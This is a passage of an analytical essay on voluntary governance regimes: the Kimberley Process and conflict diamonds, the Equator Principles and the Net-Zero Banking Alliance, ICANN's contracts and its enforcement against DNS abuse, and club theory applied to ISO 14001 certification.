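The ban stopped most legal exports, but the trade continued. *Illicit diamond flows from the Central African Republic* (Verbruggen, 2021) estimated smuggling by subtracting official exports from production, which other researchers had inferred from satellite images and field surveys.

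| | Estimated production per year (carats) | Official exports per year (carats) | Estimated share smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 400,000–500,000 | 350,000–420,000 | About 20% |
| 2016–2018 | 359,000 | 30,000 | 92% |
| 2019–2020 | 200,000 | 35,000 | 83% |

The yearly figures add up to about 1.3 million smuggled carats between 2016 and 2020, although Verbruggen gives the total as 1.2 million. These figures are rough, since estimates of production in 2017 ranged from 267,000 to 451,000 carats. Earlier smuggling may have been worse than the table suggests, as the World Bank had put the smuggled share at 25 to 40%. Even so, the share was far higher under the ban.

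Not all of these stones financed rebellion. From 2016 the scheme allowed exports from areas it judged compliant, and smugglers took large quantities out of those areas too. Some of them may have wanted only to avoid taxes and paperwork. The figures show that the embargo failed to control the trade, but not how much money armed groups received.

In IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, interviews with miners, traders and officials suggest that the embargo often hurt small-scale miners more than armed groups. From 2016, as diamond prices fell, many miners switched to gold, which faced no embargo and became a significant source of money for the conflict. The Kimberley Process lifted the last restrictions in November 2024, citing improved conditions, but IPIS attributes the decision largely to political pressure.

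Countries like this one are also hard to police. Verbruggen notes that small-scale mining produces only about 15% of the world's diamonds, but that the countries where it is common need a range of resources to carry out the controls and usually have much smaller budgets.

### Marange and Global Witness's departure

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflicts aimed at undermining legitimate governments. A diamond from a mine where government soldiers have attacked miners can therefore count as conflict-free.

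This happened at Marange, a diamond field in Zimbabwe. Between 2008 and 2011, campaigners argued that severe abuses by the security forces should disqualify its diamonds, but several participants considered the diamonds compliant. A June 2010 meeting ended in deadlock, and Zimbabwe threatened to sell the stones anyway (Omar 2010, *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval*).

In March 2011 the scheme's chairman, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, allowed Zimbabwe to begin exporting the diamonds immediately. According to Rukuni (2011), in *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist*, the United States responded by threatening companies and countries that bought them, because a state company under American sanctions was a major partner in the mines. Buyers could therefore face American penalties even though the scheme's chairman had accepted the diamonds.

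Global Witness left the Kimberley Process later that year. The gem dealer Skyjems' *Kimberley Process* attributes the decision partly to the dispute over Marange. The scheme lost a well-known critic that had helped create it, although other campaign groups remained as observers.

### Russian diamonds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Russia mined 31.5 million carats in 2025, about 32% of world output, according to EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026). The state controls Alrosa, the country's main producer. Russian diamonds still receive Kimberley certificates because the army fighting in Ukraine belongs to a government, not a rebel movement.

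As supporters of Ukraine, the G7 countries have banned Russian gem diamonds above half a carat from their own markets. They could do this without Russia's consent, which they would have needed to act through the Kimberley Process. But the bans don't bind other buyers, and African producers complain that Western governments are bypassing the scheme.

### Why the definition has not changed

The Kimberley Process's founding document calls for full respect for state sovereignty and for decisions by consensus. In practice, every participating government has a veto, while companies and campaign groups can only observe. A government can block a wider definition of conflict diamonds because it fears being accused or because it thinks the proposal is too weak.

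At the November 2025 plenary in Dubai, participants that wanted the definition of conflict diamonds to include state forces vetoed a narrower extension. The African Diamond Producers Association had proposed covering armed non-state groups in general, people and organisations under UN Security Council sanctions, and their allies. Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025) lists the six participants that the association blamed for blocking the proposal: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The campaign groups' coalition also wanted state forces included.

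African governments replied that judging state forces was outside the scheme's mandate and would divide its members. Neither side gave way, so the 2003 definition stayed in force even though both had called for a broader one. The Western governments may have feared that accepting a partial reform would end the pressure for a fuller one.

The African proposal would probably have passed under majority voting, since the association says a large majority of the scheme's reform committee supported it. Majority voting would not have extended the scheme to abuses by state forces, because most participants oppose any such change, according to IPIS. The consensus rule therefore explains why the scheme could not make a modest reform, but not why it leaves out abuses by governments. The veto also usefully gives large producers a reason to stay. Without Russia, the scheme would leave out nearly a third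 of the world's diamonds.

The next plenary, in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026, also ended without a new definition of conflict diamonds. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reported that Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, had asked delegates for an immediate decision instead of "three more years of back and forth". Participants also blocked Ukraine's attempt to put the financing of armed conflict on the agenda and failed, for the fourth year in a row, to agree on a closing statement.

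They did adopt four administrative decisions, on the secretariat's funding, its 2027 budget, continuity of leadership and the choice of Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028. The European Commission called it "untenable" that the scheme remained "paralysed by Russia and its allies". VanderLinden said the industry would ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the definition again.

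## Have the Equator Principles changed which projects banks finance?

The Equator Principles are rules for checking the environmental and social risks of large projects, such as dams, mines and pipelines, before lending to them. They have helped make such checks normal, but nobody has shown that they changed which projects banks finance. A bank that leaves can go on lending to the same clients, whereas a country that leaves the Kimberley Process loses most of its legal market for rough diamonds. Four of the largest American banks left the Equator Principles in 2024. Researchers could better test the effect of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a separate climate group that closed in 2025, and they found that its European members lent much as other banks did.

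### Categories, standards and contracts

The principles mainly cover project finance, in which lenders rely on the project's own income for repayment. If protests stop a half-built dam, the banks may lose their money, so they have a financial reason to look for such problems before lending. Activists gave them another reason by attacking Citigroup over fossil-fuel and logging projects and ABN AMRO over Indonesian palm oil (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, 2012). Citigroup, ABN AMRO, Barclays, WestLB and six other banks responded by launching the principles in June 2003.

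A member bank first sorts each project into one of three categories. Category A projects could do serious harm that is varied, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B projects could do limited and mostly reversible harm, and category C projects could do little or none. Category A and B projects need an assessment of the likely damage and a plan for managing it.

The standards a project must meet depend on the country. In 35 "designated" countries, which belong to the OECD and are on the World Bank's high-income list, a project mainly has to follow national law. Elsewhere it must meet the World Bank Group's environmental, health and safety guidelines and the performance standards of the Group's private-sector lending arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC). The bank then writes the requirements into the loan contract as covenants, or promises by the borrower.

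The Equator Principles website gives the current thresholds:

| Type of finance | When the principles apply |
|---|---|
| Project finance, or advice on it | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Corporate loan mainly for one project | The total loan and the bank's own share are each at least $50 million, the term is at least two years, and the client controls the project |
| Bridge loan of under two years | The client plans to replace it with one of the loans above |
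| Refinancing or purchase of a project | The original loan followed the principles, and the project is unfinished and largely unchanged |

BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors banks, reports in *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) that membership was 126 in June 2026, down from 138. Sweden's export credit agency joined in September, according to Equator Principles (2026).

### Contracts for borrowers, trust for banks

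If a borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can use the contract's remedies, such as withholding the next part of the loan. But the lender needs the project to finish and earn money, so it has a reason not to enforce the covenant too strictly.

The banks themselves face much less. The principles give no one any rights and create no liability to anyone (Conventus Law 2020), so villagers who lose their land to a badly run project cannot use them to sue the bank. Each member reports every year on its own deals, and the Equator Principles secretariat publishes these reports without verifying them or checking how members apply the rules. The secretariat has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*. Each full member must undergo an independent review, which examines a sample of transactions to check the bank's procedures, not conditions at the project.

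People in the industry told Haack and colleagues that a bank could get around the rules by inventing a milder risk category for a project, or by restructuring a project loan as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles did not then cover. In 2013 the members extended the principles to some corporate loans, which made the second method harder to use. They later agreed to consider a central procedure for complaints about members, but BankTrack reports that the chair has since ruled it out.

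### Why banks joined

A group of lenders, called a syndicate, usually shares a large project loan. Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, used syndicate records to study how adoption of the Equator Principles spread. They followed 761 banks that arranged project loans between 2003 and 2014, 60 of which adopted the principles.

The researchers measured peer pressure by the share of a member's lending that it arranged jointly with a particular non-member. A member that shares many loans with a non-member has to do the environmental checks on those loans alone, so it gains if the non-member joins. Non-members under the most pressure were 33% more likely to adopt the principles than those under the least. Banks that often work together may also resemble each other in ways the researchers could not measure, so similarity rather than peer pressure may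 explain some of this difference.

Campaigns mattered too, but mostly for smaller lenders. A bank with an average market share was about two thirds more likely to join if BankTrack had listed one of its deals as harmful in the previous year. For a bank whose share was one percentage point higher, there was almost no effect. Contreras and colleagues also cite research showing that the checks cost a tiny fraction of the fees banks earn for arranging a project. A rule this cheap can spread widely, but joining is then little evidence of how much business a bank would give up.

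Members did not avoid controversial projects altogether. In the study's data, 42% of observations involving members followed a year in which the bank had financed a project on BankTrack's list, compared with 19% for non-members. But members also arranged about twice as many loans, which would roughly account for the difference.

### The missing evidence on projects

Equator Principles members have provided about 80% of cross-border project finance by value since 2006, according to figures cited by Haack and colleagues. This figure measures adoption of the principles rather than their effects. Contreras and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether or how much the principles had advanced sustainable development.

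The reporting rules make such a study very difficult. Members report only deals that have reached financial close, so projects that a bank refused or a developer withdrew after seeing the conditions do not appear. Members may also leave out commercially sensitive information, and they need a client's consent to name a project. NatWest Group, for example, reports 45 project finance deals under the principles in 2025 and 28 in 2024, sorted by region and industry. Readers can't tell from those counts whether the bank changed any of the projects.

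As a result, outsiders have not been able to measure how often banks reject projects because of the principles, what conditions they add, or how they respond when borrowers break them. No one has compared displacement, pollution or deaths at projects financed under the principles with those at similar projects without such conditions. Even a list of refusals would not show how many projects the principles had stopped, because a developer refused by one bank may get a loan from another.

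BankTrack has tried to fill part of the gap with public documents. In 2020 it examined 37 projects in high-risk industries such as oil, mining and hydropower. For 24 of them, it could not find evidence of consultation with local people, a complaints procedure, or both, including 16 for which it found neither. Some of these procedures may have existed without leaving public evidence, and BankTrack did not study a comparison group. Still, consultation and complaints procedures are supposed to be visible to local people, so missing evidence of them is a worse sign than a missing loan contract would be.

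### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois and passes near the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's reservation. The tribe argued that a leak could poison its water and that construction would damage sacred sites. Banks that had adopted the Equator Principles financed the pipeline anyway, and it opened in 2017.

The banks did not clearly break the principles, which required little beyond compliance with American law. Because the United States is a designated country, the pipeline did not have to meet the IFC's standards, which in some circumstances require the consent of Indigenous peoples. The tribe disputed the assumption behind this rule, that a rich country's own laws protect people well enough.

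In 2017 BankTrack and its allies began a campaign to stop member banks from financing new fossil-fuel projects and to protect Indigenous rights. The members started revising the principles the next year. The version that took effect in 2020 asks banks to consider more than national law in designated countries and adds assessments of human rights and climate risk, but it does not ban fossil-fuel projects. The dispute therefore led to stricter rules for later projects but did not stop the project at issue.

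Critics also see weaknesses beyond the designated-country rule. BankTrack has alleged that coal plants in Bangladesh and Indonesia and an oil pipeline in Uganda and Tanzania breach the principles, although the IFC's standards apply in all four countries. These cases show that members may finance projects with serious alleged breaches, but they do not show how often, because BankTrack chose them for being controversial.

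### Can public promises trap a bank?

Haack and colleagues offer a more hopeful account, based on 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and other experts between 2009 and 2011 and more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. At first, banks mainly talked about how many of them had joined and why the principles were good for business. Campaigners replied that joining was easy and changed little. From about 2007, banks increasingly talked about the campaigners' concerns, promising training, better procedures and more openness.

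Haack and colleagues call the process behind this "moral entrapment". A bank that has made a public promise is embarrassed if it is caught breaking it. It also hires specialists to apply the principles, and they may side with the critics and push the bank to do more. One banker who handled compliance recalled that colleagues had called greater transparency impossible before they accepted it. Some banks said they had not joined because they feared the principles "may get out of control".

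On this view, letting companies join a weak regime can be wise, because their promises will gradually bind them. Strict entry rules would have kept most banks out. But the evidence concerns what banks said. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of decoupling at individual banks, or of changes in it, and cannot tell whether criticism caused the change in language. The extension of the Principles to corporate loans in 2013 fits their theory, but the refusal to create a central complaints procedure does not. The theory also assumes that a bank suffers if it goes back on its word, which depends on who is watching and what they want.

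### The American banks leave

In March 2024 the Equator Principles website no longer listed JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo or Citi, which was one of the founders, as members. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported that Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organisation, which had adopted a new legal form that January. Saldinger (2024) adds that its membership rules had also changed. JPMorgan said it had its own experts and did not need to be a member.

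Republican politicians had also suggested that membership of such groups could breach antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. None of the four banks gave this as its reason, so we cannot tell how much it mattered.

The principles now state that each bank must decide independently and that members may not propose a collective boycott of any client or project. These rules lower the legal risk, but they also give up the powerful penalty of collective refusal. A developer refused by one Equator bank can still approach the other 125, whereas a factory suspended by the Accord in Bangladesh lost its business with every member brand.

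### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, made a broader promise to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, they had to set targets for 2030 or sooner and name the industries they would tackle first. They reported on their own progress, and the main penalty was removal for failing to report.

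Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested the promise with the European Central Bank's records of nearly all bank loans to companies in the euro area. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in lending by members and non-members, so a cut that all banks made would not count as an effect of membership. They also compared the industries that members had targeted with the rest.

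In an earlier draft, Sastry and colleagues reported that lenders with commitments reduced credit to targeted industries, but no more than other banks did. In the later version, they found no sign that members withdrew from these industries, and the margin of error rules out a cut of more than 2.6% relative to other banks. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest or expand finance for renewable power faster than other banks.

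Many banks argued that they could do more good by keeping polluting clients and helping them change. Sastry and colleagues also tested this claim and found that companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets after their bank joined, and that their officially verified emissions did not fall significantly compared with those of other borrowers. However, members' environmental, social and governance ratings improved substantially after they joined.

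Setting a climate target is an early and fairly easy step for a borrower, but it did not become more common. This weakens the possible argument that less than three years is too short to test targets for 2030. The alliance may also have influenced non-members, however, which would hide some of its effect.

The alliance ended too soon for a later test. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to TerraDaily. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reported that the largest American banks left within about two months of Donald Trump's 2024 election win, ending with JPMorgan in January 2025. In April the alliance gave its remaining members more flexibility over their targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). That autumn the members voted to end the alliance, leaving only its guidance available.

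### When members can leave freely

The timing suggests that politics mattered, but it may not have been the main cause. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025) argues that fossil fuels were still profitable and that banks needed little persuasion to leave. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by about 2% on average when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the promise to be costly. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices, apparently because investors by then thought membership made little difference.

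A member that can easily leave also has power over the rules while it stays. Sastry and colleagues note that in 2022 some banks threatened to quit the alliance over strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. A regime in this position may have to choose between demanding rules and reluctant members. Public promises offer little protection, because political pressure can make breaking a promise more attractive than keeping it. If a bank's loudest critics want it to leave, moral entrapment can push it out instead of holding it to its commitments.

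The best reply is that a bank may keep following the Equator Principles after it gives up its membership. All four American banks said the principles would continue to inform their work. This is at least partly believable because they still share loans with members, who need the environmental checks anyway, and a developer seeking money from many banks will find it easier to meet the common standard from the start. Covenants in existing loans also remain in force unless the lenders agree to change them.

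But the promises became looser. Wells Fargo said it would consider the principles "where we deem appropriate". Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024) reports that Bank of America removed its explicit bans on financing coal and Arctic drilling projects. Former members also no longer have to provide the organisation with an annual report or a review, so it is even harder for outsiders to find out whether the banks' practices have changed.

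The reply is weaker for the climate alliance. Nordea, a Nordic bank, said in August 2025 that it would stand by its own climate targets regardless of what happened to the alliance, and other banks may do the same. But if membership did not change lending, as the European evidence suggests, banks had adopted few new practices that could outlast their membership.

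## Why do internet companies obey ICANN's private rules?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, decides which domain endings, such as .com and .org, work across the internet. A company that runs a domain ending has almost nothing to sell without ICANN, whereas banks that left the Equator Principles could keep lending. Companies therefore sign ICANN's contracts, but they do not follow every rule. They generally carry out rulings on trademark disputes, which are specific and cost them little. They have done less to stop fraud or check who their customers are, partly because the contracts left gaps and ICANN could not or did not enforce them fully.

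### The root and the chain of contracts

A domain name such as example.org stands in for a computer's numerical address. To find that address, a user's internet provider asks a root server which computers hold the records for .org, and those computers direct it to the records for example.org. All root servers publish the same short directory, and ICANN manages its contents.

A registry is the company that keeps the master list of names under an ending, as Verisign does for .com. Anyone can set up a rival root, and some groups have, but most people's devices never consult one. A registry missing from the shared root would be selling names that hardly anyone could reach. Few industries depend on a shared resource in this way, although access to advanced chips might play a similar role in AI.

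Most registries sell domain names through registrars, such as GoDaddy, which need ICANN's accreditation. ICANN's contract requires registrars to include certain terms in their own contracts with customers, so ICANN's rules also bind customers who have never heard of it.

| Who is bound | By a contract with | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | ICANN | The right to run the ending |
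| Registrar | ICANN and the registries | Accreditation, and with it the right to sell names |
| Customer | The registrar | The domain name |

The registrar or registry suspends a name by putting it on hold, which removes it from the directory for its ending. The website and email addresses that use the name stop working, even though the website's files are still on their host computer.

ICANN's enforcement starts with inquiries and moves through formal warnings and public breach notices to contract termination. ICANN can transfer a terminated registrar's customers to another registrar, and an emergency operator can take over a failed registry. Because ICANN can expel a company without cutting off the people who rely on it, expulsion is a more believable threat than in most private regimes. The threat seems less believable against Verisign, which added 39 million .com names in 2025.

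These contracts cover "generic" endings, which account for 63% of all domain names, according to *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026). National endings such as .uk are also in the root, but mostly under looser arrangements. When Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's .ru from the root in 2022, ICANN refused.

### Trademark disputes

Cybersquatters register a company's name as a domain name to sell it back or deceive the company's customers. In 1999 ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy to address this, based on proposals from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. Everyone who registers a name in a generic domain, such as .com, agrees to the policy.

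A trademark owner must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. An outside panel decides from written submissions. If the owner wins, the registrar must transfer or cancel the name unless the holder goes to court within ten business days.

WIPO has resolved more than 80,000 domain disputes in 25 years, including nearly 10,000 over country-code domains. It handled a record 6,282 in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Panels rejected 5% of the complaints, the parties settled 15%, and the rest ended with the domain being transferred or cancelled. Trademark owners therefore won about 94% of the cases that reached a decision.

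The trademark owner chooses which organisation hears the case and usually pays for it, much as a bond issuer chooses and pays a rating agency. This gives the organisations a reason to favour owners, but the 94% does not prove that they do, because owners have little reason to pay for weak cases and many domain holders never reply. The record caseload shows that owners find the policy useful, but it does not show that the policy deters cybersquatting.

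The policy is easy for registrars to obey. A ruling applies to one domain, and the registrar carries it out by changing a record, perhaps losing one small customer. By then, the trademark owner has already found the problem and paid for the decision.

### The duty to act on abuse

ICANN defines domain name system (DNS) abuse as phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers, secretly redirecting users to fake sites, and spam that spreads any of these. Its 2013 contracts required registrars to respond to reports of abuse. The chair of the registrars' group wrote in CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023) that many people thought this required registrars only to acknowledge a report, not to act on it. The trade news site Domain Incite called the old wording vague and barely enforceable.

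ICANN's control over domain endings achieved little in the case of .top, because the registry had no clear duty to act on abuse. According to ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025), .top had persistent abuse for years, but the registry's contract did not require it to stop the abuse.

The companies themselves proposed a stronger rule against DNS abuse, under growing government pressure, according to *Vote on inclusion of DNS abuse provisions in new ICANN contracts* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch domain .nl. In late 2023, 80% of the registries' votes and 94% of the registrars' were in favour, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation* by the GAC, the committee through which governments advise ICANN. Since 5 April 2024, registrars have had to act promptly to stop or disrupt abuse when they have actionable evidence that a domain name is being used for it. Registries have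 a similar duty.

ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months, according to ICANN (2024), and nearly 530 in the first two years. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) adds that about two thirds of the investigations led companies to stop abuse, and that they dealt with more than 25,000 names. Rose and Aaron, who work for the consultancy Interisle, found that security firms had put 88% of the names that NiceNIC, an accredited registrar, registered in 2025 on blocklists, the highest share among registrars with at least 10,000 such names. A registrar can therefore keep its accreditation while most of its new names end up on blocklists. This does not prove a breach, because the duty applies only when the registrar has evidence about a particular name.

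Independent measurements suggest that companies responded faster after the duty began, but still too slowly to protect many victims. *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up* (2025), by the research group DNSRF, tracked phishing and malware reports from September 2024 to March 2025. It found that the share of reports that led to action within a day rose from 11% to about 22%, and the share within a week from 18% to 48%. The average response took eight days, but the paper cites research showing that malicious domains last four to six hours on average.

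The DNSRF said it was too early to credit the new duty. Its data begin five months after the duty took effect and include no comparison group. National domain endings, which the duty does not cover, might have provided one. ICANN's own figures look much better. It reported that the share of abuse reports leading to successful action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024, according to SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* (2025). But that measure counts action that comes after the damage is done.

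Abusive domain registrations do not seem to have fallen. eco's *topDNS Best Practice Series Part 10* (2025) cites estimates that malicious registrations rose from 2024 to 2025 by 8%, according to the NetBeacon Institute, which the .org registry runs, or by 35%, according to Interisle. By May 2026, security firms had blocklisted 8.5 million, or 10%, of the 85 million generic domain names registered in 2025.

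Rose and Aaron project that the true share of malicious registrations may be 20%. They expect the 10% to rise to 12% as more of the names are added to blocklists, and then assume two unlisted malicious names for every three listed ones, a ratio taken from research by ICANN staff. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list, karl (2026), disputed even the 10%, objecting that blocklists are hearsay and not direct evidence. The study's sponsors also include blocklist publishers and Meta, though Interisle says they did not influence it. Still, internet and email providers use these lists to protect billions of people, so the publishers have reason to avoid false alarms.

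ICANN took enforcement action against the .top registry soon after the duty began. ICANN reported that the registry then built new systems, that companies dealt with hundreds of thousands of names, and that reported abuse fell markedly. Yet security firms blocklisted 1.8 million, or 35%, of the names registered under .top in 2025. Both accounts could be true, because a registry can suspend bad names faster while still selling many of them. The improvement may also have been temporary.

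This is possible because the duty requires companies to act on known abuse, not to prevent it. The *DNS Abuse Small Team Report* (2025) from the GNSO, which makes policy for generic names, confirms that a registrar that finds one abusive name does not have to check the customer's other names. Rose and Aaron traced at least 100,000 .loan names, many of them sequential numbers, to Funnull, a company that provides infrastructure for online scams. Only 7% of the 76,892 blocklisted .loan names had left the directory before their first anniversary. Rose and Aaron also found nearly 32,000 linked names that were not on any blocklist, all of them still active. Funnull kept buying names, some from American registrars, even after the US government sanctioned it in May 2025.

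Registrars can make money from such customers, who buy in bulk and buy repeatedly. An ICANN-sponsored study that Rose and Aaron cite found that each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations. But domains can grow through low prices without high rates of abuse. The .xyz domain added 7.2 million names in 2025, and security firms blocklisted only 3.8% of them.

ICANN also depends heavily on complaints, most of which it cannot use. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it closed 97% of abuse complaints as invalid, or about 95% excluding an unusual surge in May (ICANN, 2026). Complaints are often invalid because they are incomplete or outside ICANN's powers, so the domain names they report may still be harmful. In April 2026, ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) set out a plan to look for breaches that complaints and audits miss.

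### Who owns a domain name?

ICANN's contracts have required customers' contact details to be accurate since 1999, so that police, trademark owners and others can find out who is behind a website. But in a 2010 study for ICANN, the research organisation NORC found that only about 23% of the records it sampled were fully accurate.

The 2013 contract gave registrars more specific duties. A registrar must check that the customer's contact details are in the right format and get the customer to respond by email or phone within 15 days. If the customer does not respond, the registrar must verify the details itself or suspend the domain name. But the GNSO report cites research in which some of the registrars tested had not fully checked contact details and often left phone numbers unchecked.

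Getting accurate contact details from customers takes a registrar time and may drive some of them away, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Outsiders have also found it harder to spot false details since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, because registrars now hide most customers' details from the public. ICANN paused its own accuracy surveys that year.

Registrars question whether stricter checks would reduce abuse, since many criminals use stolen but real details. Business users reply in the same report that national domain endings with stricter checks have much less abuse, and that registrars check customers thoroughly when it suits them, as in auctions. National registries also differ in price and other rules, so stricter checks may not be the reason they have less abuse. But a 15-day limit is clearly too long to stop a phishing site that lasts a few hours,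 because a registrar can obey the rule in full and still confirm the customer's details only after the fraud is over. In mid-2026, governments were still pressing ICANN to reconsider the limit.

### American oversight and the sale of .org

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve every change. Other governments resented this, especially after Edward Snowden revealed details of American surveillance in 2013. The department announced in 2014 that it would give up the role, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused four states' request to block the handover. ICANN's new bylaws let its community groups reject its budget and remove its directors.

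Registries and registrars stayed with ICANN after US government oversight ended in 2016, and they later accepted the stricter abuse duty. This suggests that they did not comply only because of US backing, and that control of the root gives ICANN much of its power. But governments still matter, because courts enforce ICANN's contracts and the companies volunteered for the abuse duty when they feared regulation.

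Public authority also played a part in ICANN's best-known refusal. In November 2019, the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the registry for .org, which many charities use, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for about $1.1 billion. Charities feared higher prices and weaker protection for their websites. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN's board refused in April 2020, objecting to the replacement of a non-profit owner with a commercial one and to the $360 million of debt involved. Two weeks earlier, California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, had urged ICANN to reject the sale. The refusal shows that ICANN can block a large deal, but not that it would have done so without the attorney general's pressure.

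### Does ICANN depend too much on the companies it regulates?

Nearly all of ICANN's income comes from registries and registrars, mostly as fees on each name they sell or renew, and the fees are the same for fraudulent names. But they come to less than 50 cents per name per year, so the 8.5 million blocklisted names would have earned ICANN roughly $4 million of its annual income of about $150 million. Losing that money would hurt ICANN much less than losing such customers would hurt a registrar that relies on them.

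The companies' votes are a more serious problem. New contract terms generally need their approval, and they hold half the votes in a two-part council that needs a majority in each part to pass binding policies. In September 2023, weeks before the vote on the abuse duty, ICANN's board rejected its review teams' proposals to offer financial incentives for preventing abuse and to trigger enforcement automatically when abuse reached set levels. It also refused to publish reports naming the companies that contributed most to abuse. Governments had earlier accepted that there were procedural grounds for rejecting similar ideas, but still thought some of the ideas were useful.

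The votes also make the rules more legitimate, and the companies did use them to accept a real duty. Many large registrars already had fairly low levels of abuse, so they may have had to change less than their laxer competitors to meet it. The Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration also depended on brands agreeing to it, but unions helped write that contract and could enforce it. Phishing victims have no similar right under ICANN's contracts.

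The need for agreement also slows reform. In early 2026, a working group began discussing a duty to check linked names. It aims to publish its first report by February 2027, almost three years after the abuse duty took effect. The GNSO has put off work on limiting new customers' access to automated bulk registration until that group makes progress.

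## When do voluntary regimes improve conduct, and when do they serve as cover?

Voluntary regimes tend to improve conduct when outsiders can detect a breach and being caught would hurt a company more than complying. ICANN's registrars carry out trademark rulings, where anyone can verify compliance, but do much less to meet duties that are harder to check. The UN Global Compact and the early version of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside inspectors, and researchers found no real improvement in their members' conduct. The Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation when breaches were easy to detect, buyers were powerful and compliance costs were low, but its main members began to leave in 2026 after a Brazilian state made membership expensive.

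### Clubs and the temptation to cheat

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compare a voluntary programme to a club. Membership mainly requires companies to change how they operate, and in return they can use the club's good name. A company could make the same changes alone, but outsiders can't easily see inside its factories, so they have little reason to believe its promises. The club's name is valuable only if non-members can't use it, and it does little to distinguish any one company if the whole industry belongs.

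A company can join a voluntary regime and change nothing, because outsiders can't see inside its factories. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) calls this shirking and lists three remedies: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

In a hypothetical example, a company gains 3 from joining a club, spends 2 complying with its rules, and loses 10 if it is exposed as a cheat.

| Invented payoffs | 10% chance of exposure | 30% chance of exposure |
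|---|---|---|
| Join and comply | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Join without complying | 3 − (0.1 × 10) = 2 | 3 − (0.3 × 10) = 0 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

A company profits more from cheating than from complying if the chance of exposure is below 20%. At 20%, the expected cost of exposure equals the cost of complying, and above that, complying is more profitable.

The benefit of joining is the same whether the company complies or cheats. Raising it from 3 to 6 would attract more members without giving them a reason to comply. The increase would encourage compliance only if companies lost the benefit when the club exposed their cheating, for instance through expulsion.

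Now suppose that complying would cost a dirtier company 4. At a 10% chance of exposure, it joins and cheats. At 30%, it has no reason to join, because it would gain nothing by cheating and lose 1 by complying. Weak checks can therefore attract the worst companies, while strict checks can leave a club with few members.

The example leaves out companies that cannot comply. Potoski and Prakash's review notes that small firms often join because a customer insists, but lack the staff or knowledge to follow the rules.

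Some companies seem to weigh the risks when deciding how fully to comply with a voluntary standard. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies in China with certificates from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). How fully these companies complied depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected and their own abilities. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore behave quite differently.

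### Does ISO 14001 make factories obey the law?

ISO launched its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. A certified site must review its environmental practices, make named people responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. The standard doesn't set pollution limits. Setting up the management system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

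Potoski and Prakash used data on 3,709 American facilities to test whether certification improved compliance with clean air law. About 4% of the facilities were certified by the end of 2001. Their main estimate is that certification reduced the time a facility spent violating the law by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The published margin of error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 52 days.

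The unadjusted difference between the groups was much smaller. Certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5%, a gap of about 4 days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical correction for selection, which implies that the certified facilities would have done worse than the others without certification.

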